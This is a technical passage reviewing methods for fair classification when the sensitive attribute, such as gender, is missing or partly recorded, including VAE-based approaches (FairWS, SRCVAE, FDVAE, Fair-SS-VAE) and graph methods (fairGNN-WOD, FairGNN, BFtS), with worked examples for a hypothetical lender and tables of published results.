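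The weight β on the KL term has a similar effect. In a VAE with one latent vector and a fixed decoder variance $\sigma^2$, dividing the whole objective by β leaves the best solution unchanged but changes the decoder variance to $\beta\sigma^2$. At β = 0.01, a variance of 1 therefore acts like 0.01. This helps explain why FairWS needs a small β.

### Rebuilding the words

The alternative is a decoder that predicts the message word by word. *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) writes the probability of a message with T words as

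$$p(x\mid z)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},z).$$

The decoder predicts each word from z and all the previous words, which makes it strong enough to do without z.

Suppose half of the writers are women and every message contains three words that each completely reveal the writer's gender. A decoder that predicts every word separately and ignores z can only give each of these words a probability of one half, so it loses $3\log 2$, or 2.08, on the three words. Storing gender in z removes this loss and adds at least $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the average KL term. The ELBO can rise by up to 1.39, so training favours storing gender.

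A decoder that reads the previous words has a loss of 0.69 on the first revealing word, then can use that word to predict the other two with no further loss. Storing gender in z would reduce the reconstruction loss by 0.69 but add at least 0.69 to the KL term, so training does not favor storing it there, even though the messages are just as revealing as before.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) encountered this problem in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, when nearly all of their ordinary training runs of a sentence VAE ended with a KL term of zero. They tried two remedies. KL annealing gradually raises the weight on the KL term from zero to one, so the encoder can begin to use z before the penalty applies. Word dropout hides some of the previous words from the decoder, which forces it to rely more on z.

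With these remedies, the KL term on news text was 2, and the total loss per test sentence was 101, compared with 100 for an ordinary language model. When the decoder could not see any previous words, the KL term rose to 15. The VAE then did better than an ordinary model under the same restriction (a loss of 125 against 135), but much worse than either model that could read the previous words. So z held substantial information only when the decoder was poor at predicting text.

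*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) explains why a model that has started to collapse rarely recovers. The KL term pulls each σ towards 1 with a force of $1/\sigma-\sigma$, while reconstruction pulls it down. Both forces vanish as σ approaches 1, but with a strong decoder the reconstruction force vanishes faster. If the reconstruction force were $2(1-\sigma)^2$, for example, the KL force would be three times as strong at σ = 0.5 (1.5 against 0.5) and about ten times as strong at σ = 0.9 (0.21 against 0.02). To counter this, Demisse adds less noise when drawing z and leaves the KL term unchanged. This reduced the number of collapsed dimensions from 16 to 1 on images of handwritten digits, but the experiments did not include text.

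Even a text VAE that avoids collapse may not encode anything useful about the writer. *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?* (Bosc and Vincent, 2020) found that these models tend to memorise the first words and the length of a sentence. In a lender's messages, the first words would often be a greeting. Versions that treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words, or that start from a pretrained language model, produced latent vectors that better predicted topic or sentiment.

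Newer systems often use a language model for both the encoder and the decoder, and *LangVAE and LangSpace* (2025) provides software for building them. Such decoders predict text very well, which makes collapse more likely. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) avoids word-by-word decoding and instead represents the order of the text in the latent variables.

A lender does not need to generate messages. It would probably do better with a decoder that predicts word counts, like the one Louizos and colleagues used for product reviews, because that decoder cannot predict one revealing word from another.

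### FairWS on anime reviews

The only text dataset in the FairWS experiments is Animate, which contains the profiles and reviews of 12,772 users of an anime website. The classifier predicts whether a user's favourite titles have an average ranking in the top 400. The reviews are the relevant features $x^r$, and the profile data are $x^z$.

The "sensitive attribute" is whether a user gives favourite titles an average score above 8. This is neither a demographic attribute nor one that needs legal protection from discrimination. Zhu and colleagues suggest that reviews may also reveal age and occupation, but they did not test this.

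| Method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0.755 ± 0.001 | 0.330 ± 0.001 | 0.391 ± 0.001 |
| Given the true attribute | 0.738 ± 0.008 | 0.202 ± 0.005 | 0.264 ± 0.003 |
| Reviews deleted | 0.715 ± 0.002 | 0.193 ± 0.002 | 0.273 ± 0.002 |
| Penalty on average word embeddings | 0.726 ± 0.017 | 0.257 ± 0.010 | 0.329 ± 0.012 |
| SRCVAE | 0.717 ± 0.009 | 0.188 ± 0.021 | 0.253 ± 0.017 |
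| FairWS, no mutual-information penalty | 0.726 ± 0.016 | 0.173 ± 0.014 | 0.247 ± 0.016 |
| FairWS with the penalty | 0.732 ± 0.020 | 0.178 ± 0.016 | 0.263 ± 0.012 |

Without the mutual-information penalty, FairWS reduced the parity gap by 37% and lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy. With the penalty, its parity gap almost matched that of the classifier given the true attribute, and its accuracy was only 0.6 points lower. This is a better result than on the credit graph. FairWS also had a much smaller gap than the classifier with a penalty on average word embeddings, at about the same accuracy, so *a* was a better proxy here than a general-purpose text vector.

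FairWS's advantage over deleting the reviews is less certain. In the journal version, deletion gave a slightly larger parity gap and lower accuracy than FairWS. In the preprint by Zhu and colleagues, deletion gave a parity gap of 0.197 and an equal opportunity gap of 0.106, both much smaller than FairWS's, with an accuracy of 0.699.

The attribute is also unusually easy to infer, because reviewers often state how much they liked something, whereas few state their age. The encoder for a also receives the label, which is informative because the website's ranking depends partly on scores, and people whose favourites rank highly probably tend to give high scores.

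Zhu and colleagues checked whether the variable a matched the attribute by sorting the training users into two clusters by their values of a and comparing the clusters with the true groups. The AUC was 0.78 without the penalty and 0.79 with it. Clustering the raw text vectors gave 0.54, but that method did not use the label. For a yes-or-no guess, the AUC is one half plus half the difference between the groups in the rate of "yes". If the true rates of positive labels differ between the groups by about as much as the plain classifier's average predictions (0.391), the label alone would give an AUC of about 0.70. The reviews may therefore have added much less than the comparison with 0.54 suggests. SRCVAE, whose encoder also receives the label, had an AUC of 0.69.

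The Animate test shows that FairWS can run on text and reduce a gap related to opinions that reviewers express openly. It provides no evidence that *a* would represent gender or age if a lender applied the same method to its messages.

### Demographic attributes and graphs with text

No published study appears to use a VAE to infer a real demographic attribute from text for fair classification. A lender could instead ask a language model to estimate each applicant's gender from their text. Because the request names the attribute, the answer is at least an estimate of gender, whereas a VAE's latent vector might encode something else, such as the applicant's reason for writing. But the language model can make errors like those in Lee's study, and making an explicit guess about every applicant raises its own privacy problems.

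Text could also be combined with links. *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs* (2025), a review, argues that fair graph methods should extend to graphs whose nodes carry text. It suggests using language models to remove sensitive attributes from the text or to check the vectors that a graph neural network produces, but it doesn't test either proposal. No method yet seems to infer an unrecorded attribute from the text on a graph's nodes.

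The lender could attach a vector encoding each applicant's messages to that applicant's node. If linked applicants are similar enough in age (homophily), averaging the vectors over neighbours would strengthen weak clues about age. But if a flood hits one town and its residents all write to the lender about repairs, averaging would also strengthen the flood-related signal in their vectors.

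## Training a fair classifier on the inferred attribute

Once the autoencoder has produced an inferred attribute for every past applicant, the lender trains the classifier that will make its decisions. The autoencoder's weights stay fixed from here on. The classifier h takes an applicant's features x and outputs a score, its estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. Training follows the usual recipe, with the inferred attribute z in place of S:

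$$E[\ell(h(x),y)]+\lambda\,D(h(x),z),$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error and D measures how strongly the scores depend on z.

The weight λ determines which features are worth using. Suppose that using the model of an applicant's car lowers the prediction error by 0.01 but raises D by 0.03. At λ = 0.2 the penalty rises by 0.006, which is less than the drop in error, so the classifier uses the feature. At λ = 0.5 the penalty rises by 0.015, and training pushes the classifier to ignore the feature.

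FairWS uses covariance for D, and SRCVAE uses HGR correlation.

### What covariance can miss

Covariance works well if the attribute has two values. Let a share p of applicants have S = 1, and let the average scores of the two groups be $m_1$ and $m_0$. Then $E[h(x)S]=p\,m_1$, and the overall average score is $p\,m_1+(1-p)m_0$, so

$$\text{Cov}(h(x),S)=p\,m_1-p\big(p\,m_1+(1-p)m_0\big)=p(1-p)(m_1-m_0).$$

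Up to sign, the covariance equals the demographic parity gap in average scores multiplied by $p(1-p)$. If 30% of applicants are women ($p = 0.3$) and the average scores are 0.5 for women and 0.7 for men, its absolute value is 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.042. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for two equal groups but about 0.01 for a group that makes up 1% of applicants. The same gap therefore adds about 1/25 as much to the penalty for the smaller group, so a λ that protects women may do almost nothing for a small minority.

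The inferred attribute in FairWS is a vector a of continuous numbers, so zero covariance between a and the classifier's scores does not guarantee that men and women get the same average score. Suppose a has one entry, and the encoder places 50 women at 0, 25 married men at −1 and 25 single men at 1. Every woman gets a score of 0.3 and every man 0.7. The gap is 0.4, but the covariance is zero because the contributions of married and single men cancel out. The penalty would work if gender were a weighted sum of the entries of a, because scores that have zero covariance with every entry also have zero covariance with any weighted sum of them. However, no term in FairWS's objective makes the encoder arrange people that way.

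A classifier can also reduce the covariance by pulling every score towards the average, as the test of FairWS with random features suggested. This leaves the ranking of applicants unchanged, so a lender that approves the top 20% would still approve the same people. When Zhu and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 0.05 on Adult, both fairness gaps fell considerably and accuracy fell slightly. Some of the reduction in the gaps may come from the classifier making less confident predictions.

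### The HGR penalty

SRCVAE estimates HGR with two networks, as it does in its first stage, but now one network transforms the classifier's score and the other transforms z:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\psi_f,\psi_g}\;E[\ell(h_\theta(x),y)]+\lambda_{DP}\,\widehat{\text{HGR}}_{\psi_f,\psi_g}(h_\theta(x),z).$$

The encoder gives a distribution over z for each person, so Grari and colleagues draw 200 values of z per person from it.

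In the example with the married and single men, the second network could square z, putting all the men at 1 and leaving the women at 0. The HGR correlation is then 1, its maximum. Pulling the scores towards the average doesn't help the classifier, because the first network can stretch them out again. HGR also covers yes-or-no decisions at any cut-off, since a decision is a function of the score.

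For a binary decision and a binary attribute, HGR has a simple relation to the parity gap:

$$\text{HGR}(\hat Y,S)=\text{gap}\times\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}},$$

where q is the overall approval rate. HGR also gives less weight to small groups, though the effect is milder than with covariance. With the approval rate held fixed, a gap affecting 1% of applicants counts about five times less than the same gap between equal halves.

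HGR has the disadvantage of needing two extra networks and an adversarial training loop, whereas covariance is a direct calculation. On small batches, the networks may also find chance correlations. Grari and colleagues chose HGR because it had worked better in earlier studies with continuous vectors, and they report that it also worked better with SRCVAE. The published comparisons of FairWS with SRCVAE can't show which penalty is better, because the two methods also use different autoencoders.

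### SRCVAE's results

On Adult, a classifier trained without the penalty had a p-rule of 29.5%. With $\lambda_{DP}=0.5$ the p-rule rose to 83.1%, and accuracy fell slightly. If a classifier predicts a high income for 25% of men, it does so for about 7% of women at a p-rule of 29.5% and about 21% at 83.1%. The method reached 83.1%, which passes the 80% threshold used in US employment cases, without access to anyone's gender.

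However, the result is sensitive to λ. A separate chart in the paper by Grari and colleagues shows p-rules of 31.8% without the penalty, 70.4% at λ = 0.45 and 88.3% at λ = 0.50, so an increase of 0.05 took the classifier past the 80% threshold. The other chart shows a p-rule of 83.1% at the same λ of 0.50. A lender could watch the estimated HGR between its scores and z fall during training, but could not see which p-rule it had reached.

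Grari and colleagues also plotted accuracy against fairness for a range of weights, using five random splits each of Adult and the credit card dataset Default. SRCVAE was more accurate than competing methods that also lacked the attribute at every level of fairness except the very lowest. A classifier trained with the true attribute did better still. These curves compare the methods at equal fairness, so they are more informative than Zhu and colleagues' table, in which FairWS seems to beat a classifier that has the true attribute.

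### When a low penalty guarantees fairness

The theoretical argument for penalising z instead of S is a theorem in Grari and colleagues' paper. If Z contains S, then

$$\text{HGR}(\hat Y,Z)\ge\text{HGR}(\hat Y,S).$$

If S is part of Z, every function of S is also a function of Z. HGR takes a maximum over these functions, so its value for Z can't be lower than its value for S.

This puts a limit on unfairness. Suppose that half of a lender's applicants are women, that it approves 40% of all applicants, and that training has reduced the true HGR between decisions and Z to 0.1. By the formula above, the parity gap between women and men is at most 0.098, even if Z also contains age, race and a dozen other things. (The networks' estimate of HGR is not enough for this, because it may be too low.)

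The theorem limits unfairness but not the loss of accuracy, because its inequality contains no term for accuracy. Still, Grari and colleagues cite it when they write that wrongly treating a feature as influenced by gender usually reduces accuracy only slightly. The more information Z contains, the more the classifier has to avoid using, which can lower its accuracy.

The guarantee also no longer holds if Z only partly captures S. In the earlier example with four types of applicant, the guessed gender was right for 75% of people, and the lender approved half of each guessed group. A penalty on dependence between decisions and guesses would be zero, although the real gap in approval rates between genders is 30 percentage points.

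Such a gap can arise only if the classifier has features that predict where the inferred attribute is likely to be wrong, as the applicant's type does in that example. If the errors were random, no feature could predict them. For example, with equal groups and 20% of values flipped at random, the HGR with the inferred attribute would be 60% of the HGR with true gender. The penalty would understate the unfairness, but reducing the penalty to zero would still remove the unfairness. SRCVAE's random draws of z add this harmless kind of noise.

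Errors related to the features are more dangerous, and FairWS is especially vulnerable to them because its classifier receives occupation and weekly hours, while the encoder that infers *a* does not. If the classifier can use those features to identify some of the men whom the encoder misclassified as women, and past decisions favoured men, then it can lower its prediction error by favouring these men without increasing the penalty.

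### Inferring the attribute from the label

The label y is also evidence about S, but methods differ in whether they use it. SRCVAE and FairWS feed y to the encoder. *fairGNN-WOD*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, leaves y out of the encoder's input and also penalises HGR between the latent vector Z and y, because the features can still carry information about the label.

One of their reasons is that it would be unethical for a bank to infer an applicant's race from its own loan decision. The other is that past bias can distort the inference. If most people with favourable outcomes have features typical of men, the model may classify successful women as men.

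Suppose a lender has 100 women, 10 of whom have y = 1, and 100 men, 30 of whom do. A person with y = 1 has a 75% probability of being a man, compared with 44% for a person with y = 0. The label is therefore evidence about gender, but it is weak, because a guess based on it alone would be right only 60% of the time.

Now suppose the encoder just copies the label, so z equals y. A perfect predictor then has an HGR of 1 with z and receives the largest possible penalty. The penalty is zero only when predictions are independent of the label, and the most accurate predictor that meets this condition rejects everyone. Accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, and the parity gap falls from 20 points to zero. This looks like a success on a fairness chart, although z contains no information about gender beyond what the label reveals.

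If z contains both gender and y, the theorem applies and the classifier will be fair when the penalty is zero, but it will be just as useless. SRCVAE's small loss of accuracy on Adult suggests that z was not mainly a copy of the label in that experiment, though it may be on other data.

### Separate penalties for each label

SRCVAE has a second version, for equalized odds, that largely avoids this problem. It splits the training data by label and applies a separate HGR penalty to each part:

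$$E[\ell(h(x),y)]+\lambda_0\,\widehat{\text{HGR}}(h(x),z\mid y=0)+\lambda_1\,\widehat{\text{HGR}}(h(x),z\mid y=1).$$

Each penalty has its own pair of networks. The first penalty reduces the gap between the two groups' false positive rates, and the second the gap between their false negative rates. Setting $\lambda_0=0$ would leave only the penalty for equal opportunity. The theorem also applies here, with each HGR calculated among people who share a label.

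A copy of y has the same value for everyone with y = 1, and a constant can't correlate with anything. The copy therefore adds nothing to either penalty, and a perfect predictor can use all its information. In experiments that measured fairness by the sum of the two gaps, Grari and colleagues again found that SRCVAE was more accurate than its competitors at nearly every level of fairness, but less accurate than a method given the true attribute.

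Equalized odds does not help a lender that distrusts its own past decisions and therefore wants demographic parity. The criterion treats those decisions as correct labels, so it would preserve any bias they contain.

### Forcing the attribute to be independent of the label

Wang, Liu and colleagues' solution has the reverse weakness. They write that a fair inference of S requires S, or the latent vector behind it, to be independent of y. But in the invented lender's data, true gender is related to y, with an HGR of 0.25. An inferred attribute that is independent of y therefore cannot match gender exactly. It can come close, as in this case:

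| | Inferred women | Inferred men |
|---|---|---|
| Women with y = 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Women with y = 0 | 80 | 10 |
| Men with y = 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Men with y = 0 | 0 | 70 |

The inferred attribute is right for 90% of people. Each inferred group has 100 members, of whom 20 have y = 1, so the inferred attribute is independent of the label. A perfect predictor then approves 20% of each inferred group and receives no penalty, but it approves 10% of the real women and 30% of the real men, a 20-point gap that demographic parity was supposed to remove.

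The autoencoder satisfies the independence penalty by classifying ten successful men as women and ten unsuccessful women as men. *fairGNN-WOD* freezes the autoencoder to stop the classifier from changing people's inferred gender, but this doesn't prevent these misclassifications, because the penalty is applied while the autoencoder is still training.

The harm this does depends on the lender's aim and its data. A perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity anyway, so the missed gap matters only for demographic parity. If women and men had y = 1 equally often, gender would in fact be independent of the label, and the penalty would remove only unrelated information. The harm is greatest when the groups' labels differ most, including when past decisions were heavily biased.

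### The experimental evidence

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested their choice to exclude label information when inferring the attribute by training a variant of fairGNN-WOD without this exclusion. The variant was less fair on the credit graph and the two Pokec networks, and they attribute this to a worse proxy for the attribute.

This is the only direct evidence on the dispute among the three methods, and it favours excluding the label. It applies most clearly to fairGNN-WOD's design, where a single yes-or-no variable has to explain the whole graph. If the best two-way division of Pokec users follows the label, the variable cannot also represent region, the sensitive attribute. Penalising dependence on the label rules out that division and makes region a more likely choice. SRCVAE and FairWS infer vectors, which can represent both the label and the sensitive attribute, so excluding the label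 may help them less.

The variant also seems to differ from the other methods in how it uses the label. In fairGNN-WOD's equations, the encoder takes only features and links, so without the penalty, label information can leak in through them. SRCVAE and FairWS give the encoder the label directly and train the decoder to reconstruct it, which rewards copying it much more strongly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much harm direct copying does.

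The comparison also does not show that the inferred attribute became more accurate, because it measures the fairness of the finished classifier. The benefit may also depend on the choice of attribute. If region has little to do with a Pokec user's field of work, forcing the inferred attribute to be independent of the label does little harm. It would do much more harm for a lender whose past approvals differed sharply between women and men. Other researchers have published trained models from an attempt to reproduce *fairGNN-WOD*, but their description of the models includes no results.

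A lender could also leave the label y out of both the encoder and the decoder without forcing the inferred attribute to be independent of y. This removes the direct incentive to copy y but still lets the inferred attribute correlate with it, as true gender may do. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested a variant that, judging by its equations, was close to this compromise, and it was less fair than full independence on their three graphs. Nobody seems to have tried this compromise with SRCVAE or FairWS.

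## When the attribute is recorded for some people

SRCVAE, FairWS and fairGNN-WOD all work without anyone's recorded gender. A lender may know it for some applicants, for example because they filled in an optional field on a form. The lender can use even a few hundred recorded values to tie a latent variable to gender rather than to something else, and to check how often the inferred gender is right.

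Payment links may divide a lender's customers into two groups that could reflect either age or town. If the lender knows the ages of 200 customers and finds equal shares of older people in both groups, the division is unrelated to age. If it sets aside 200 recorded values and the inferred attribute matches 170 of them, the accuracy is 85%, give or take five percentage points. That figure applies to the other customers only if the 200 resemble them, which is doubtful when people choose whether to disclose the attribute.

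### Estimating the missing values

FairGNN, which Dai and Wang proposed in 2020, is an early method for graphs with a few recorded values. It combines three networks:

1. A graph convolutional network learns from the people with a recorded attribute and estimates it for everyone else.
2. A graph neural network turns each person's features and links into a representation and predicts the label from it.
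3. An adversary predicts the known or estimated attribute from that representation, while the classifier trains to make this harder.

An extra penalty discourages predictions that vary with the estimated attribute. Dai and Wang randomly chose which people had a recorded attribute (200 in each Pokec network and 50 of the 403 basketball players), so the recorded values were representative of each dataset.

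*Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) objects that FairGNN rounds each estimate to a definite group. When few values are recorded, many estimates will be close to 50%, and rounding hides which ones are.

### FDVAE

Wang, Wu and colleagues use recorded values inside an autoencoder. Their method, FDVAE (Fairness Disentanglement Variational Autoencoder), resembles FairWS. One latent vector u is meant to hold information about the sensitive attribute s, and another, v, everything else. The features again fall into two sets, $x_s$ (related to the attribute) and $x_o$ (unrelated):

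$$p(s,x_s,x_o,y)=\iint p(u)\,p(v)\,p(s\mid u)\,p(x_s\mid u,s)\,p(x_o\mid v)\,p(y\mid u,v)\,du\,dv.$$

The important addition is $p(s\mid u)$, a decoder that predicts the attribute from u. Suppose an applicant has stated that she is a woman. If u stores race but contains no information about gender, the best probability the decoder can give is 0.5, which contributes −0.69 to the ELBO. If u stores gender well enough for the decoder to give a probability of 0.95, the contribution is −0.05. FairWS has no term that rewards storing gender over race in this way. For people who left the field blank, the decoder estimates the probability that they belong to each group.

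This only works if the encoder has to infer u from the features. One of the published equations also gives the encoder s as an input. The encoder could then copy s into u, and the decoder could recover s from u, without either learning how to infer gender for people who left the field blank. The method needs the version in another equation, which leaves s out.

As in SRCVAE, an adversarial penalty on HGR correlation keeps the two vectors independent. Wang, Wu and colleagues write that the model separates the features by itself, so the lender would not have to choose them as they would with FairWS. However, their equations take the two sets of features as given.

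### A gap weighted by probabilities

FDVAE measures unfairness without assigning anyone to a definite group. Let $p_i$ be the inferred probability that person i is a man and $\hat y_i$ the predicted probability of approval. The estimated group disparity (EGD) is the difference between two weighted averages:

$$\text{EGD}=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,\hat y_i}{\sum_i p_i}-\frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)\,\hat y_i}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}.$$

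For example, four applicants might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 of being a man, and approval scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. The weighted average score is 0.63 for men and 0.47 for women, so the EGD is 0.16. Rounding the probabilities would give averages of 0.65 and 0.45, a gap of 0.20.

If training can change the membership probabilities as well as the scores, it can reduce the EGD without changing any applicant's score. For example, setting every $p_i$ to 0.5 makes both averages 0.55 and the gap zero. FDVAE prevents this with a stop-gradient, which treats the membership probabilities as constants when the gradient of the EGD is computed.

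The final version of the loss includes a second change that seems to make it ineffective. Wang, Wu and colleagues replace $\hat y_i$ with the prediction of an auxiliary classifier, trained without any fairness penalty, to stop the model from reducing its measured unfairness by sacrificing accuracy. But the formula then contains only the membership probabilities and the auxiliary predictions, and neither depends on the main classifier's weights. Changing those weights can't change the loss, so minimising it doesn't make the main classifier fairer. If the optimiser could adjust the auxiliary classifier instead, that classifier would become fairer, but the lender doesn't use it to make decisions.

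The loss could still affect the main classifier if it shared layers with the auxiliary classifier, or if the auxiliary predictions replaced only some of the main classifier's predictions. The text describes this replacement for people without a recorded label, but the printed formula applies it to everyone. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that FDVAE became much less fair when they removed the loss, so their code probably differs from the formula. The code presumably also takes the absolute value of the gap, because the printed loss keeps falling after the gap reaches zero, which would reward favouring women over men.

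### FDVAE's results

The experiments used the Adult data, 6,150 criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset and 202,599 photographs of celebrities from CelebA, with gender as the sensitive attribute in all three. FDVAE had the smallest gaps on each:

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FairRF | 0.829 ± 0.003 | 0.084 ± 0.008 | 0.097 ± 0.023 |
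| Adult | FDVAE | 0.841 ± 0.012 | 0.068 ± 0.008 | 0.054 ± 0.010 |
| COMPAS | FairDA | 0.612 ± 0.024 | 0.095 ± 0.008 | 0.097 ± 0.016 |
| COMPAS | FDVAE | 0.652 ± 0.031 | 0.091 ± 0.007 | 0.093 ± 0.013 |
| CelebA | FairDA | 0.841 ± 0.019 | 0.115 ± 0.008 | 0.187 ± 0.016 |
| CelebA | FDVAE | 0.827 ± 0.024 | 0.107 ± 0.036 | 0.116 ± 0.005 |

For each dataset, the table shows the competing method with the smallest parity gap. FDVAE's gap is clearly smaller than that method's on Adult, but its advantage on the other two datasets is well within the variation between runs.

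FDVAE also had much more information about the attribute than most of the competing methods, which use none of its recorded values. The experiments hid the attribute for 20% or 40% of the favoured group and 10% or 20% of the other, so between 60% and 90% of each group's values remained. A more demanding comparison would be with a classifier that applies an ordinary fairness penalty to the people with recorded values and ignores gender for the rest.

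*FairSplit* (2026) tested a method of this kind on CelebA. People without a recorded attribute contributed only to the prediction error. A plain classifier had a parity gap of 52.8 percentage points. The method's gap was 21.8 points with 10% of the attributes missing, 28.0 with 30% and 46.5 with 70%. Wrong values widened the gap more than missing ones did. Flipping 10% of the attributes at random gave a gap of 28.3 points, and flipping 30% eliminated the benefit.

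These numbers suggest that poor guesses may help little. FDVAE recovered the hidden values correctly for only 62% to 70% of people. If a lender fills in 30% of its records with guesses that are wrong a third of the time, a tenth of all its values will be wrong. In *FairSplit*'s test, 10% wrong values and 30% missing values led to almost the same gap. This is only a rough comparison, because the two methods differ and FDVAE keeps probabilities rather than single guesses. But it gives a lender with many recorded values a reason to try the simple approach first.

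### Why the blanks are uneven

People have reasons to leave the field blank, and the reasons often depend on the attribute itself. Jiang and colleagues give the example of job applicants who withhold their gender when another gender dominates the occupation, or their age when they apply for an entry-level job. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring in hiring, distinguishes three cases:

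- Values are missing completely at random if disclosure has nothing to do with the person, which the study considers nearly impossible.
- Values are missing at random if disclosure depends only on recorded features, such as education. A lender can then correct for it by using those features.
- Values are missing not at random if disclosure depends on the sensitive attribute even among people with the same features. The recorded data alone cannot reveal the size of the resulting bias.

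Suppose a lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and 80% of the men but 40% of the women state their gender. Men make up two thirds of the applicants with a recorded gender and a quarter of those without. If an applicant left the field blank and their other features don't indicate gender, an estimator trained on the first group will give them a 67% probability of being a man, when the correct probability is 25%.

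Instead of estimating gender, a lender might measure the gap in approval rates between men and women using only the people who stated their gender. This works if disclosure depends on gender alone, because the women who answered are then a fair sample of women. It fails if disclosure also depends on how people expect to be treated. Suppose the lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and 240 of the 400 approved women stated their gender but only 160 of the 600 rejected women did. The approval rate among women with a recorded gender is then 60%, the same as for men, so the records don't show the 20-point gap.

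Missing values don't always change which method looks best, however. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, repeated fairness audits on US census survey data while hiding race and sex labels from the methods being tested. In some runs, the largest group kept its labels four times as often as the others. Across all runs with hidden labels, the recommended method changed in 37.3% of comparisons. Repeating the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%, though these repeated audits also drew different samples of people, which makes their results vary more. Tomar always used complete labels to choose the recommended method, which a lender would not have, so the result covers the effect of missing labels on training, not on measuring unfairness.

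### Learning who withholds the attribute

Jiang and colleagues treat a blank as information. Their model, Fair-SS-VAE, assumes that every person has a true attribute a, which the lender never sees directly, and an entry $\tilde a$ in the record, which may be "man", "woman" or blank. The autoencoder learns the probability of each entry for each group along with everything else, and combines it with what the features suggest:

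$$q(a\mid x,\tilde a)\;\propto\; q(a\mid x)\,P(\tilde a\mid a).$$

In the lender's case, 20% of men and 60% of women leave the field blank. If a person's other features make "man" and "woman" equally likely, a blank lowers the probability that the person is a man from 50% to $0.5\times0.2/(0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.6)$, or 25%. A prior on $P(\tilde a\mid a)$ makes false entries unlikely and also stops the model from swapping the meanings of "man" and "woman".

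To measure unfairness, the method draws a complete set of attributes from these probabilities, computes the chosen fairness gap, and averages the result over 100 draws. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this average. For a gap between 0 and 1, the error with 100 draws is at most about 0.14 with 95% confidence, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take over 18,000 draws. The actual error should be much smaller than the bound, because each draw covers thousands of people.

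Fair-SS-VAE also uses a stop-gradient and an auxiliary classifier, but avoids the problem in FDVAE's formula. The equal opportunity gap depends on the true labels, and the auxiliary classifier fills in only any that are missing. The main classifier's predictions stay in the fairness loss, so the optimiser can still reduce the loss by making them fairer.

Jiang and colleagues tested Fair-SS-VAE on Adult, with gender and then race as the attribute, and on CelebA. They hid a quarter of the labels, and hid the attribute twice as often in one group as in the other (10% and 20%, 20% and 40%, or 40% and 80%). At similar accuracy, Fair-SS-VAE generally had smaller equalized odds and equal opportunity gaps than FairRF, FairDA and a method that first predicted the missing values. Removing the stop-gradients made the results worse, except in a few cases where little of the attribute was missing.

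The model was less reliable at estimating how often each group withholds the attribute. For gender in the Adult dataset, when the true rates were 40% and 80%, it estimated 43% and 86%. But when the true rates were 20% and 40%, it estimated 32% and 35%, almost missing the difference between the groups. These rates are hard to estimate because the model doesn't know which group a person with a missing value belongs to. Jiang and colleagues did not test a version without the learned rates, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from them.

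### Assuming the worst about the blanks

Another response is to accept that nobody can recover the pattern and prepare for the worst one. *Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes* (Lina and Silva, 2023) illustrates the danger with a small network of credit applicants. Among those with a recorded gender, the parity gap is 0.25. Filling in each blank with the most common gender among the person's neighbours lowers the gap to 0.09, while filling them in the least favourable way raises it to 0.47. A classifier trained on the data filled in from neighbours therefore has little apparent bias to correct.

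An adversary who wanted to hide bias could choose which values to withhold. Lina and Silva prove that a version of this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. They instead use a simple rule, hiding the attribute of the people with the fewest links, for whom graph networks tend to be less accurate. When this left fewer than half of the values recorded, ordinary imputation understated the correlation between attribute and label on every dataset. Wrong guesses put people in the wrong group, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Imputation did only slightly better when the values were missing at random, so bias can be hidden even without an adversary.

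Their method, Better Fair than Sorry (BFtS), trains three networks together. The classifier C predicts the label, the adversary A predicts the attribute from C's representation of each person, and the imputer I fills in the blanks:

$$\min_C\;\mathcal{L}_C+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_A,\qquad \max_A\;\mathcal{L}_A,\qquad \min_I\;\mathcal{L}_I-\beta\,\mathcal{L}_A.$$

$\mathcal{L}_C$ is the prediction error, $\mathcal{L}_I$ is the imputer's error on recorded values, and $\mathcal{L}_A$ is high when the adversary succeeds. Suppose a rejected applicant left the gender field blank, and the features make man and woman equally likely. If the classifier represents this applicant much like the recorded women, the imputer infers "woman" because that helps the adversary. The classifier then has to remove a larger difference between the groups. FDVAE and Fair-SS-VAE stop the fairness loss from influencing anyone's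 inferred group. BFtS allows this influence but reverses it, which makes the data look less fair.

In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Lina and Silva describe the goal as minimising the worst bias over a set of plausible attribute distributions. The restriction to plausible distributions is essential because an imputer that could divide people in any way could put all approved applicants in one group and all rejected applicants in the other. Only a classifier that treats all applicants identically would then have no gap. Lina and Silva prove that the best classifier reaches demographic parity even under the worst imputation, but the proof leaves out $\mathcal{L}_I$. In practice, β determines how far the imputer can depart from the evidence, and they found that BFtS can overestimate the true bias.

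The table gives parity gaps in percentage points. The sensitive attribute is race in Bail, which contains 18,876 defendants in US state courts, and gender in German, which contains 1,000 bank clients.

| Dataset | Plain network | FairGNN, 30% recorded | BFtS, 30% recorded | BFtS, none recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 19.1 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Credit | 12.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| German | 8.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
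| Basketball | 13.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Pokec-z | 12.1 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
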